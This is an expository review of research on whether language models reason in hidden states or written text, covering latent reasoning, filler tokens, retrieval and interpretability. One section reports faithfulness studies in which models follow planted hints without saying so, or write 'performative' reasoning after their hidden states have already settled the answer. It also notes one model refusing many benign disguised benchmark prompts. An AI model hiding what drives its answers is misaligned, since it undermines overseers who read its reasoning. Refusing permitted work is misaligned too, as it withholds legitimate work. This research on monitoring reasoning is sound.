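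*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) also uses hidden states to diversify written solutions. While the model runs, a small network learns to predict the states in deep layers from those in shallow ones. The method treats poor predictions as a sign that the model is doing something new, and favours that direction.

Searching among continuous thoughts is harder because Coconut and CODI have no built-in way to sample them. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces randomness in two ways. One method, *dropout*, switches off randomly chosen units in the network during each thought, and the other adds random noise to the thought itself. Running the model repeatedly then gives different paths and sometimes different answers.

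The program still has to choose among the paths, and an ordinary scorer can't evaluate them, so You et al. trained one that can. For each thought in the training data, they had the model complete the problem 128 times with fresh randomness and used the share of correct answers to measure the thought's quality. The scorer learned to identify the better thoughts at each step, and a path's score is the sum of its thoughts' scores.

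With Coconut on GPT-2, four sampled paths included a correct answer for 46.7 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 34.0 per cent for a single run without randomness. But accuracy was only 34.5 per cent when the scorer chose one of the four, so it captured little of the gain from sampling. With eight paths, the scorer reached 35.4 per cent and a majority vote reached 33.6 per cent. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) also trains a scorer on latent thoughts and uses it to guide sampling.

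More randomness doesn't always improve search. In *GTS*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 Coconut paths per problem and measured how much the best one raised the log-odds of the correct answer's first token. With dropout switching off 10 per cent of units, the best path raised the log-odds by 1.09 on average, roughly tripling the odds. At 50 per cent, the best path was on average worse than the path without dropout. Sampling the tokens of a written chain raised the log-odds by 9.94 in a model of the same size, but the share of problems with a substantial gain was almost the same as for Coconut with mild dropout.

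To fix this, they add a small network that takes each thought as input and predicts what kind of noise would be useful there. They train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding paths that end in correct answers, and with enough samples it finds correct answers more reliably than fixed noise does. A written chain doesn't need this extra network because the model can already sample its tokens. In principle the same search can run in either medium, but with present methods it is much easier to set up in text.

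### Filler tokens and the case for computation alone

If extra computation explains most of the gain from reasoning, it should help even when the model doesn't compare alternatives or write out steps. Researchers test this with *filler tokens*, which are meaningless tokens, such as dots, placed between the question and the answer. A dot contains no information about the problem, but the model computes a hidden state for it at every layer and can use those states through attention when it generates the answer.

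In early tests, Wei and colleagues' model gained nothing from dots, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites similar findings for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Pfau and colleagues tested whether transformers could learn to use fillers at all. They gave a small model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, lists of digit strings and asked whether the digits of any three strings summed to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

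With 12 strings of three digits, the model that answered immediately was right 66 per cent of the time, close to chance on this data, while the model with dots was right every time. The model can divide the work among the dots, using each one to add a pair of strings and look for a third that cancels the sum. To check that the model was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer of them, and accuracy rose steadily with the number available.

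Learning to use the dots was difficult. A model trained only on examples with dots did no better than one without them. The successful models were also trained on examples that wrote out all the pair sums, which a transformer can compute in parallel. Training on examples in which each step depended on the previous one didn't enable the models to use dots.

The filler dots are all identical and known in advance, so unlike written tokens, they pass no results on to the next forward pass. A hundred dots therefore add a hundred parallel computations but almost no serial depth. For this reason, Pfau and colleagues don't expect filler dots to let a transformer solve problems like the graph problem at every size, which a long enough chain of thought can do.

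Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without writing reasoning. It solved 45 per cent of them, and 51 per cent when the prompt included a count from 1 to 300 before the answer. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger effect in DeepSeek V3, whose accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31 to 61 per cent.

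This is the best evidence for the compute-only version, since the added text had no bearing on the problem. But it doesn't explain most of the benefit of written reasoning. When Opus 4.5 could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6 per cent of Greenblatt's problems, so the filler gave only about an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did. Having the model count to 3,000 as a longer filler didn't raise accuracy further.

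Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values, such as the solution of the first equation, from the hidden states at the filler positions. These values appeared in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, as when the model answered without fillers. The computation looked like one ordinary forward pass spread over more positions, rather than like a written solution, in which each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

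Brauer and colleagues then copied the states at the filler positions from one problem into another that differed in an intermediate value. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second. The model gave that answer outright in only 6.4 per cent of cases, so the copied states usually didn't determine the result. But their specific contents did affect it, which the latent-path view predicts and a purely quantitative account of computation doesn't.

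Filler tokens don't always help by adding computation on the question. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) blocked the filler positions from reading the question while Qwen3-235B, an open model, multiplied four-digit numbers. The fillers still helped in a test without worked examples in the prompt. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda suggest that the fillers may shift the model's attention or the positions of its tokens.

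Types of extra computation also differ. *Catch Your Breath* (2025) points out that looping makes a model deeper, while pause tokens, a trainable kind of filler, make it wider. Cheng and Zhang also tested a model with six pause tokens, which gave it as many extra positions as the models with six continuous thoughts. It did nearly as well as those models on routes as long as those in training, but clearly worse on longer routes. Copying its states between graphs showed no sign of a forward search.

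A defender of Wang's version of the hypothesis could fairly reply that it concerns serial computation, which fillers barely increase. But this makes the hypothesis difficult to test on its own. Serial steps can build on one another only if each step passes intermediate results to the next, which again raises the question of whether text or hidden states carry those results.

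## The view that models retrieve rather than reason

On all the views so far, a model works out its answer, though they differ about where. On the retrieval view, the model mostly finds its answer among things it has stored. This name covers two claims. The first, which nobody disputes, is that engineers have built some systems to look things up. The second is that language models in general are recalling training material even when they appear to reason. The success of the lookup systems is not evidence for the second claim.

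### Systems that look things up

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a program turns a question into a vector, finds the stored passages whose vectors are closest to it, and adds those passages to the language model's prompt along with the question.

A *nearest-neighbour language model* does a lookup for every token it predicts. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained model over a large collection of text and stored a pair for each token, consisting of a hidden state $k_i$ that represents the preceding text and the token $v_i$ itself. When the model continues a new text $x$, the program compares its current hidden state $f(x)$ with the stored ones and takes the closest 1,024, called $\mathcal{N}$. Each possible next token $y$ then gets a probability that depends on how close its neighbours are:

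$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \;\propto \sum_{(k_i, v_i) \in \mathcal{N},\; v_i = y} \exp\big(-d(k_i, f(x))\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance. The program mixes this with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the text so far is "Dickens wrote" and the program retrieves only three neighbours. Two of them, at distance 1, continued with "Oliver", and one, at distance 2, continued with "Bleak". The lookup gives "Oliver" a probability of 0.84. If the model alone gives it 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the mixture gives it 0.36.

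The lookup improved predictions on Wikipedia text even when the store contained only the model's own training text. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a model on 100 million tokens and gave it a store of 3 billion tokens. It predicted new text better than a model trained on all 3 billion. The lookup helped most with rare patterns such as facts, names and near-duplicate sentences, so these results are about memory rather than problems with several steps.

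### How a lookup differs from a latent path

Lookups and latent paths both depend on which vectors are close together, and so does every ordinary language model. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that a standard output layer also scores each word by how well its vector matches the vector for the text so far. A model that compares vectors therefore isn't necessarily retrieving.

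A lookup retrieves items that already exist. It can blend several of them, as Khandelwal and colleagues' system does, but it gives zero probability to any word that followed none of the retrieved neighbours. A latent path computes each state from the one before, so its result need not match any stored item. In the exact version of Guu and colleagues' method, two steps from A produce a vector with 1s at D and E, although nobody has stored an entry for "two links from A".

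A single lookup may not answer a question that needs two facts. Suppose a collection contains one passage saying that Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House, and another that gives Utzon's birthplace as Copenhagen without mentioning the building. The question "Where was the designer of the Sydney Opera House born?" closely matches the first passage, but it doesn't name Utzon, so nothing in it singles out the second. A single lookup would succeed only if the collection already contained the combined fact.

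Iterated retrieval solves this by searching again. After finding the first passage, the system asks for the birthplace of Jørn Utzon and finds the second. The new query depends on the earlier result, and the lookup can't write that query itself. Usually a language model writes it, so the step that connects the two facts happens outside the retrieval. (A model that has memorised both facts may also be able to connect them within its layers.)

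### What a single query can return

Even one lookup has a mathematical limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider $n$ documents, each represented by a vector of length one with $d$ entries. A query, also a vector of length one, should return $k$ of them, and each of these must score at least $2\gamma$ higher than every other document. If some query exists for every possible set of $k$ documents, then

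$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

The proof compares volumes. Queries that return different sets must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius $1 + \gamma$, which limits how many there can be.

With a million documents and $\gamma = 0.1$, a system needs vectors of at least 52 numbers to be able to return any set of 10 documents, and at least 3,296 numbers to be able to return any set of 1,000. According to Weller and colleagues, most large web search systems use vectors of fewer than 1,000 numbers.

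They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short profiles of the form "Jon likes apples" and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?". Each question has two correct profiles. Leading single-vector models struggled to find even 20 per cent of the correct profiles among their top 100 results. On a version with only 46 profiles, the best of these models still placed less than 60 per cent of the correct profiles in its top two. The theorem can't explain that second failure, because vectors of 12 numbers can separate every pair of the 46 profiles. The models' vectors were long enough, but training hadn't taught the models to separate the pairs. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had all 46 profiles in its prompt, it answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

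The limit applies to a single query vector. A system can get around it by sending several queries or storing several vectors per document. The limit also concerns only retrieval systems, so it doesn't help decide whether a language model's own answers come from recall.

### The claim that models only recall

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes language models as doing "universal approximate retrieval". A model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word, mixing material from its training, rather than looking up documents, so it can't be relied on to reproduce even an answer it trained on. On this account, an answer can count as recall even if no document contains it.

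His main evidence comes from Blocks World, a set of planning problems about stacking blocks. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30 per cent of them. Kambhampati's group then disguised the names of the actions and objects while keeping the structure of the problems, and GPT-4's performance collapsed. The new names did not affect standard planning programs. Kambhampati compares the difficulty of testing models to that of testing job candidates by asking why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning when it was first asked, but a good answer today mostly shows that the candidate has prepared.

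The disguised problems are good evidence that GPT-4 relied on familiar words, but they don't show how large the recalled pieces were. If models recall whole solutions, they should fail whenever their training data contains no similar solution. If the pieces can be as small as one method, such as the formula for the slope of a line, then a model that combines several methods to solve a new problem is still retrieving, and so are most mathematics students.

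### Tracing answers to training documents

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which training documents a model's answers depended on. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions to each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope between two points and simple equations, and each model got only the types it could solve reliably.

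The direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the answers, but this would cost far too much. Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect instead:

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $f$ for the log-probability of its answer. The gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ shows how training on document $x$ changes the weights, and the matrix $H$ adjusts for the curvature of the loss. A document scores highly if training on it makes the answer more probable. Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million documents this way for each question.

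| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Do different questions depend on the same documents? | Mostly not | Often, if they need the same procedure |
| Influence of individual documents | Usually larger, and more variable | Usually smaller |
| Was the answer in the 500 most influential documents? | For 55 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger | Twice with the smaller model, never with the larger |
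| Typical sources | Wikipedia and trivia | Mathematics, code and question-and-answer sites |

The sample did contain answers to intermediate steps for at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but none of those documents ranked in the top 500. For the slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents always included some that gave the method as a formula or as code. Ruis and colleagues also tried questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and these mostly didn't share influential documents.

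This is good evidence that the models weren't copying solutions to these problems. It is less conclusive because the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, and documents with the solutions could have been outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and I see no reason to disagree, since sums with small numbers are so common.

The tasks were also routine. A model that can calculate a slope still learned the method from its training documents, so Kambhampati could call this retrieving a procedure.

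*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) adds evidence that procedures can be learned separately from facts. Models trained first on abstract, rule-based data later learned more from ordinary text, code and mathematics, even though the abstract data contained no solutions to copy.

### Changing familiar problems

If models recall solutions, small changes to a familiar problem should lower their accuracy. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87 to 79 per cent, while GPT-4o stayed at 95.

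A second test added a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy from 93 to 77 per cent for o1-preview and from 81 to 18 per cent for the small model Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate solution steps from their training data, where nearly every number in a word problem matters.

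A retest gave the first result little support. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this removed the effect in 4 of those 8. There were only two models for which they found no better explanation than learned patterns. They didn't retest the irrelevant clauses, which had caused much larger drops.

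Later models cope better with those too. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that distracting material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, not in the newer o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. On harder material, though, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that a red herring in graduate economics problems lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, whether or not the models reasoned by default. People fall for red herrings too, so a drop of this size could come from recall or from fallible reasoning.

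In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised AIME problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3 per cent on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8 per cent, while some open models lost about half of theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52 per cent, mainly because it refused many of the prompts. The small losses show that the best models don't need familiar formatting. But the original problems have been public since 2024 or 2025, so a model could decode one and then recall its solution.

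*MemoReason* (2026) separates recall from reading more directly. It replaces the people, places and other entities in a document with fictitious ones and asks questions that require reasoning about the text. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the correct answers, but only three did when the answers stayed the same. Remembered facts therefore seem to help models even when the document contains everything they need. The significant drops on date and arithmetic questions ranged from about 4 to 16 percentage points, so memory accounts for only part of the models' success.

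### Proofs of open problems

Altered textbook problems still closely resemble problems in the training data. An unsolved problem is a harder test because nobody has written a solution for a model to copy.

In February 2026, a team of 11 mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten research problems they had solved but not published. They kept their solutions off the internet, according to Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI models solved more than half of the problems within the week allowed, with varying amounts of human help. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* explains that the problems were lemmas, intermediate results on the way to larger theorems, so they were smaller than the famous open questions.

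AI systems have since solved some of those too. *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, lists several from theoretical computer science. One of them, on quantum games, is a problem that Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, 2026). Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how an amateur, Liam Price, got a solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement.

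These proofs rule out the claim that models can only copy solutions. An obscure paper might contain a forgotten answer to a minor problem, but it is unlikely to contain the answer to one that specialists had spent years on. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* raises a different doubt about one Erdős result, suggesting that the company may have tried many open problems until the model solved one. That would make the success less impressive, but the model would still have produced a new proof. This doubt doesn't apply to First Proof, because the mathematicians chose the ten questions in advance.

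A new proof is consistent with the claim that models recombine learned methods, because it can consist entirely of known techniques in a new arrangement, as many human proofs do. Kambhampati can also reply that he has always accepted that models are good at generating ideas, provided that something else checks them. But a checker only accepts or rejects what it receives. Whatever produced the proof still had to choose suitable methods from an enormous number of possibilities and fit them to an unfamiliar problem, and most people would call that reasoning.

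In this form, the retrieval claim is about where the parts of a solution come from, and is compatible with all the other views about how a model combines them. The models that solved these problems could use both hidden states and written text, and some may have searched widely, so their success doesn't show which of these mattered most.

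## Do hidden states or written words settle the answer in ordinary models?

To combine learned methods into a solution, a model has to keep track of intermediate results. An ordinary model, trained only to produce tokens, could keep them in its hidden states, in its text or in both. The two are hard to separate because a written word affects the answer only through the hidden states the model computes when it reads the word back, so changing the word changes those states too. An experiment can still test whether an intermediate result has to pass through the written word or can reach the answer through hidden states computed before it.

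### Hints that the text leaves out

The best-known experiments test *faithfulness*, or how accurately written reasoning describes what produced the answer. Researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. If the chain of thought never mentions the hint, they count it as unfaithful. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a biased prompt can distort written reasoning that never mentions the bias, and a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models also fail to acknowledge hints. Lanham and colleagues (2023) instead damaged the chain of thought, for example by replacing it with dots, and showed that the text sometimes has no effect on the answer.

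Newer reasoning models mention hints more often than these results might suggest, though not always where users can see it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to 12 open models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer text. That share ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. Only 11.8 per cent of all cases had no such words in either place. Counting keywords can overstate how often models disclose a hint's influence, since a model can mention the professor cited in a hint without saying that the professor's opinion determined its answer.

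Neither kind of count shows whether the words produced the answer. Suppose a hint favours F in the graph problem, and the model writes "C leads to H, and H leads to F", then answers F. The text doesn't mention the hint, but the false step about C may still have led the model to F.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured this possibility. They first reproduced the usual result on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which left the hint out of at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought in which they had followed it. They then split the hint's effect in two. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the model's text without the hint, $x_h$ the question with the hint and $c_h$ the text the model then writes. If $p$ is the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over questions, then

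$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

If the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 without the hint, 0.25 when only the question contains the hint, and 0.45 when only the text comes from the hinted run, then the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.40.

The indirect effect is a good measure of the hint's influence through the words. The model reads $c_h$ with a question that has no hint, so it computes all its hidden states afresh, and the hint can affect them only through the words. The direct effect includes everything else, such as the influence of hidden states at the text's positions that received information about the hint through attention.

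With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was a label in the question's metadata, which gives the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the suggested option. Both routes therefore affect the answer, in proportions that depend on the hint. The analysis was meant to use only chains of thought that never mentioned the hint, but the language model that sorted them missed 69 per cent of the mentions that human readers found, so some of the indirect effect may come from texts that did mention it.

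Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions result from brevity. When they sampled 16 chains of thought per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90 per cent for Gemma 3 4B but below 50 per cent for the other two models. This is weak support for their argument, because a model that mentions the hint only 13 per cent of the time would have an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and most of its texts would still omit it.

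### Resampling one sentence at a time

Adding a hint changes the whole text, but Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested single sentences in *Thought Anchors*. They used a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and picked ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution, giving 20 chains of thought that averaged 144 sentences.

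One problem was to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in base 2. The model started from the fact that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which suggests 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. To find out how much a sentence matters, Bogdan and colleagues had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence, and 100 times from just before it, so that it could write something else there. From the second set, they kept only the runs in which the new sentence $T_i$ differed in meaning from the original $S_i$, and compared the final answers $A'$ of those runs with the answers $A$ of the first set:

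$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier point had the most influence. Calculations had less, although they had the largest effect in an older kind of test, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer. Both findings make sense if a plan largely determines which calculations follow. A calculation would then change the answer the model gives when stopped at that point, but the model would have done the calculation anyway.

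This is good evidence that the words matter. The only randomness is in the choice of tokens, so if continuations from one point end in different answers, the hidden states at that point can't have settled the answer. Something the model wrote afterwards must have determined it.

The choice of problems guaranteed that some sentences would influence the answer, because a model that solves a problem half the time hasn't settled the answer when it starts writing. On a problem it always solves, resampling would show little influence for any sentence. Bogdan and colleagues left out the part of each chain after the point where more than 98 per cent of continuations gave the same answer. A sentence can also influence the answer without containing an intermediate result. If the model happens to write "Let me check the first digit", the words may select a calculation that the hidden states then carry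 out.

### Training on the wrong reasoning

If a model relies on the meaning of its written steps, it should perform worse when trained on steps from other problems. Kambhampati's research group tested this in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and the route.

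The records came from A*, a standard search procedure that always continues from the cell with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g$ is the number of steps taken to reach cell $n$ and $h$ is the distance still to go if there were no walls. For a cell reached in 7 steps, with the goal 7 columns and 5 rows away, $f$ is 7 + 12 = 19. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check whether a record the model writes is valid.

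Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched records did about as well as models trained on the correct ones, and better on types of maze that hadn't appeared in training. Both did much better than models trained without any records. Even models trained on correct records often wrote an invalid search followed by a correct route. Reinforcement learning on the final answer then made the routes more accurate without making the searches more valid.

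These results show that intermediate text can help a model without describing how to solve the problem. This fits the finding that filler tokens sometimes help, though the mismatched records Valmeekam and colleagues used were more than filler because they still had the format of a search. The results don't show that models trained on relevant text ignore it. A model trained on mismatched records can't get the route from them, because they contain no information about its maze. It has to find the route another way, and it can do part of that work while writing the route move by move.

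The invalid searches from the correctly trained models are more relevant, but an invalid search can still contain useful parts. To find out whether the model used them, someone would have to change one step of the recorded search and see whether the route changed.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

Instead of changing the text, researchers can check whether the hidden states contain the answer before the text does. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, stopped DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B at many points along their chains of thought. At each point they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

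- A probe predicted it from the hidden states at all the tokens so far. A simpler probe that used only one token's state did no better than chance.
- The model had to answer immediately.
- Another language model read the text so far and named the answer it pointed to, if there was one.

On MMLU, whose exam questions in 57 subjects mostly test recall, the probe and the immediate answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the text-reading model's rate of improvement and the probe's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind its hidden states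 even on the harder questions.

They call the early-decided cases "performative". When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Throughout, the probe gave the same option a probability above 90 per cent.

Stopping early reduced accuracy only slightly. On MMLU, a program ended DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent, and used the probe's answer. This kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80 per cent also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

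The immediate answers show that the model can already use the information the probe detects, without writing more. But an early preference can change. On a question about Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to the correct answer.

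It isn't clear whether the hidden states or the written text usually changes first. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write that it was reconsidering after a jump in the probe's prediction as at other times, which suggests that the text followed the hidden states. For GPT-OSS, such remarks tended to come before the jumps. The results depended heavily on how large a jump had to be to count and how many steps the comparison covered.

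Other probes predict only whether an answer will be correct. Wang cites work by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in which hidden states contained information about the correctness of intermediate and even future answers before the model had finished writing its reasoning. This is weaker evidence that the answer is already settled, because a probe could learn to recognise easy questions and predict success on them before the model had worked anything out.

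### Swapping an unwritten intermediate result

Interventions can show whether the model uses what a probe finds. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports interventions on Claude, the company's own model. They use J-space, the system of word-linked directions that J-CoT also builds on. The strongest directions at any moment correspond to a short list of words, which the model may not have written.

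In one experiment, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the list partway through the layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden state $h$. If the two directions are the columns of a matrix $V$, and $V^\dagger$ is the matrix that measures how much of each $h$ contains, the new state is

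$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^\dagger h$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers in $c$. Amounts of 0.9 for "spider" and 0.1 for "ant" become 0.1 and 0.9, and the rest of the state stays the same. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, repeats this on 50 questions with one unwritten intermediate step. The swap produced the predicted new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth, so the model seems to use the intermediate concept to work out the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap changes the answer directly, which could happen if the direction for "spider" already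 contained some of "8".

The intermediate results also appeared in the order of the calculation. When Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" without writing out any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers. Together with the swaps, this largely meets the conditions for calling a latent path "reasoning", since the intermediate results are readable, ordered and used.

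A test with Spanish passages shows why finding a word in a model's hidden state with a probe isn't enough to show that the output depends on it. "Spanish" appeared in J-space at similar rates whether Claude had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Swapping it for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

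J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's hidden states, and the method can find only concepts that correspond to a single token. Some swaps fail, particularly those involving numbers given in words. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, but Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on an open model. Anthropic also published a commentary by him.

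In the spider and arithmetic tests, the model could not write anything before answering, so the intermediate results had to be in its hidden states. The tests show that ordinary models can reason for a few steps without writing them down, but not that they rely on the same hidden states when they do write them down.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position across a range of layers, but spared those for the words the model was about to produce. Strong versions of this brought accuracy close to zero on questions with an unwritten intermediate step. On GSM8K problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers' explanation is that the written steps held results the model would otherwise have had to keep in J-space. If so, the same model can keep an intermediate result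 in J-space or in its written text, and it depends less on J-space when it writes out its steps.

### Steering and the shape of the path

A swap replaces one specific result with another, whereas *steering* adds a direction to the hidden states to push the model towards a kind of behaviour. Wang cites He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), who improved accuracy by steering a small number of features related to reasoning, without asking the model for a chain of thought. In larger models, the gains approached those from written reasoning, with shorter outputs. This shows that hidden states can affect how well a model reasons. But the added direction is the same for every problem, so it can't contain any problem's intermediate results. It may instead make the model work more carefully, much as the instruction to think step by step does.

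Other researchers study the shape of the path. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' embeddings. They shifted the blend gradually from one country to the other and measured where the hidden state lay on the line between the states produced by each country alone. In the early layers, the hidden state moved in proportion to the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to one end of the line, then switched sharply to the other.

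Hidden states can therefore settle on one reading of an ambiguous input without the model writing anything. This weakens the argument that a model must write a token to commit to one option, though the experiment concerned the identity of a word in the prompt rather than a result the model had worked out. The shape of the path through hidden states also doesn't show, on its own, that the answer depends on that shape. For instance, the path could turn sharply whenever the model starts a new sentence, and a researcher might mistake the turn for a reasoning step.

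### Wang's comparison and a better test

Wang's tests on three open models compare hidden states and written text most directly. On a corrected version of GSM8K, removing the chosen hidden state lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points more than a sham removal did. Copying the state into a failed run raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than a sham copy did. Corrupting the text alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points less than removing the state alone.

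These results favour the latent-path view for grade-school arithmetic, but that last comparison has a flaw. When a program corrupts the text, the later hidden states change as well, so keeping the chosen state means holding or restoring its earlier value. If that value comes from a run with intact text, it may already contain the results of the lines that the program corrupted, and the text would still be contributing to the answer through the hidden state. Removing a state can also damage the model's ability to read its text, which would make the hidden state look more important than it is. Wang doesn't explain how the program holds the state fixed, and gives no error bars or sample sizes for differences of a few points.

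Matching the computation doesn't solve this problem, because it can't separate a word from the hidden states that the word produces.

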